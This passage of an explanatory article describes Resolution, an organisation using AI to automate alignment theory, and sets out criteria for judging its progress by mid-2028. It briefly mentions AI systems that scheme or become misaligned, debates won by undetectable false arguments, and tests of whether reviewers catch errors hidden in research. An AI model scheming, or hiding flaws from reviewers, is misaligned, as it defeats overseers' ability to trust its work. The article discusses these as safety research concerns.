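In its launch announcement, Resolution cites the paper by Bowkis and colleagues and says its founders aren't confident that automation will work in time, even if the AI systems involved aren't scheming. They reason that if human-level AI is possible, automated alignment research must be possible too, but perhaps only after the systems doing it have become misaligned. They also think current models have much less research judgement than the best people.

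They also depend on the companies they are trying to influence. The most capable models may be unavailable to outsiders for long periods, and a company may refuse access to an organisation without strong security. Resolution expects to reach its full size around the middle of 2028, when the period in which Irving forecasts superintelligence, two to three years away, begins. Resolution's researchers have already published the patterning experiment on a large reward model, but that work continues Timaeus's earlier research and provides little evidence about whether automation speeds up theory.

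### What to look for by mid-2028

Irving would count it as a success if theory or small experiments showed that one training method overcomes a particular obstacle and another doesn't, and AI companies changed their methods as a result. He would also value proof that an obstacle is real. In earlier experiments at OpenAI, people playing the two sides of a debate found that a complicated false argument could win because neither side could find its flaw. Irving says there is still no good solution. If Resolution proved that every practical form of debate has this weakness, companies would have a strong reason not to rely on debate.

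The easiest way to test automated research on the four programmes is to give a model a problem that is already stated exactly. For example, Appel and Kosoy asked whether a fast algorithm can match their regret bound for reinforcement learning. A model that can settle decades-old conjectures ought to have a reasonable chance of answering this, and its answer would show that automation can help at least one programme. A new definition, such as a version of regret that lets physicalist agents learn, would be a more impressive result if independent researchers adopted it and proved useful theorems with it.

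Singular learning theory has not yet produced forecasts of which goal a network will learn. The strongest evidence that automated research can speed up theoretical work would be such a forecast, made with a theory that AI had helped to develop. The forecast would have to hold in cases that ordinary experiments had not already covered. If a developer then changed how it trained a frontier model because of such forecasts, automated theory would have influenced that model.

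Hundreds of correct theorems would count against the plan if none improved predictions about real networks. Experiments would also count against it if reviewers, even with AI help, kept missing serious errors that another team had hidden in the research. The case for Resolution's approach would also be weaker if company researchers, using the same AI models and no new theory, learned to predict alignment failures first.
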